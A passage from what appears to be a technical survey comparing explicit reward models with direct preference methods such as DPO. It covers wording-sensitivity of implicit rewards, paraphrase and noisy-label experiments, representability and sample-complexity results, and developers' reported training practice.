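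Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of this. They show that a policy can learn to verify correct answers without learning to generate them. They trained both kinds of reward model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Finding such a route is much harder than checking one. The implicit reward model was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit one 98.0%, although the implicit one's policy couldn't generate a single correct route.

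Their explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. Suppose a policy answers a question with "Yes" 40% of the time, "Sure" 20%, "No" 30% and "Nope" 10%, and the judge prefers "Yes" to "No". DPO raises the logit of "Yes" and lowers that of "No". If each moves by 1, "Sure" and "Nope" both lose a third of their probability, so their implicit rewards fall equally and the policy learns nothing about which is better. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of the answer, where "Sure" is probably close to "Yes", so it can rank "Sure" above "Nope" without having been trained on either.

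In a test that used statements to agree or disagree with, explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original answers perfectly. When those answers were paraphrased, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

The two explanations are hard to distinguish with the evidence so far. The result with the word-counting reward fits both, since a model that relies on exact wording is at no disadvantage when the reward depends on it. But Swamy and colleagues predict that a reward model should help most on long tasks that require planning, while Razin and colleagues' explanation suggests it should help most when good answers can take many forms.

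Noisy labels may be another reason to keep a reward model. An experiment in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* used human comparisons with randomized labels. DPO still drove its training loss close to zero by memorizing the labels, and its loss on new data rose. The explicit reward model's loss stayed near that of random guessing. Its output layer has one weight per internal feature, whereas a policy's has one for every combination of feature and vocabulary token. With 4,096 features and 128,000 tokens, the reward model has 4,096 output weights and the policy has about 524 million.

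Asghari and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from online training. They report that the best method they tried without a reward model did somewhat better than offline training but fell well short of their online method. They don't say which methods they tried or how much they tuned them, and they mention no repeated runs. Their reward model also made the extra training on unlabelled prompts possible, so the result doesn't only reflect how accurate its scores were.

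### Where the advantage disappears

Direct methods have no separate reward model to train, store and update as the policy changes, and no separate set of scores for the policy to exploit. Their implicit rewards can also be more accurate than those of an explicit reward model. Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on chat comparisons. On mathematics and code, the implicit rewards did as well as the explicit ones or better, but they did worse on new chat responses and on paraphrases and translations.

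In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show that, with unlimited data, which approach performs better depends on what each model can represent.

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | both find the best policy |
| yes | no | the reward model does at least as well, and online DPO may not catch up |
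| no | yes | DPO does at least as well |
| no | no | equal if both can represent the same rewards, though online DPO can beat both; otherwise either can win |

The third row is a warning against using a small reward model to save money. For summarization, though, Swamy and colleagues found that a much smaller reward model picked the best of several summaries almost as well as a full-sized one. The gap may be larger on harder tasks.

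Shi and colleagues find a case where a reward model does better than DPO with limited data. If only k of d features affect the reward, DPO's error after n comparisons is at least of order d/n, while a reward model restricted to k features has an error of order k·log(d)/n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the reward model needs about 14 times fewer comparisons to reach the same error, ignoring constants. But finding the best k features requires a hard search. The error bound for a more practical estimator shrinks only like √(k·log(d)/n), which in this example is lower than DPO's d/n only below about 14,500 comparisons, again ignoring constants.

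These results don't settle which approach is better for the same amount of computation. Swamy and colleagues matched the number of gradient steps, but the online version also had to generate 25 summaries per prompt. Nan and colleagues roughly matched computation, but both methods they compared train the policy directly. A proper test would give the direct method the GPU-hours that the reward model uses, for more samples or more tuning.

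A developer can run a small version of the accuracy test before deciding, by training a reward model and a DPO policy on the same few thousand labels and measuring how often each ranks the preferred response first on 1,000 held-out comparisons. The developer can then repeat the test with paraphrased responses and with prompts from a domain that the training data don't cover. If the reward model has no advantage, the main remaining reasons to keep it are choosing pairs and training on unlabelled prompts. If the judge is automated and practical to call on every sample, a learned copy of it adds errors and saves little.

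### What developers have described

Training on fresh responses is established practice. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* cites Anthropic's 2022 work on Claude and Meta's Llama reports as examples of iterative online training. Swamy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers of the most capable models almost always use a reward model followed by online reinforcement learning. Neither account mentions deliberate exploration by these developers.

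The DeepMind study shows that at least one large developer is researching deliberate exploration. Its prompts came from a collection the company routinely uses for post-training, but the study describes an experiment, not how the company trained a released model. The developers' reports these papers cite are from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show whether any developer now chooses its comparisons deliberately.
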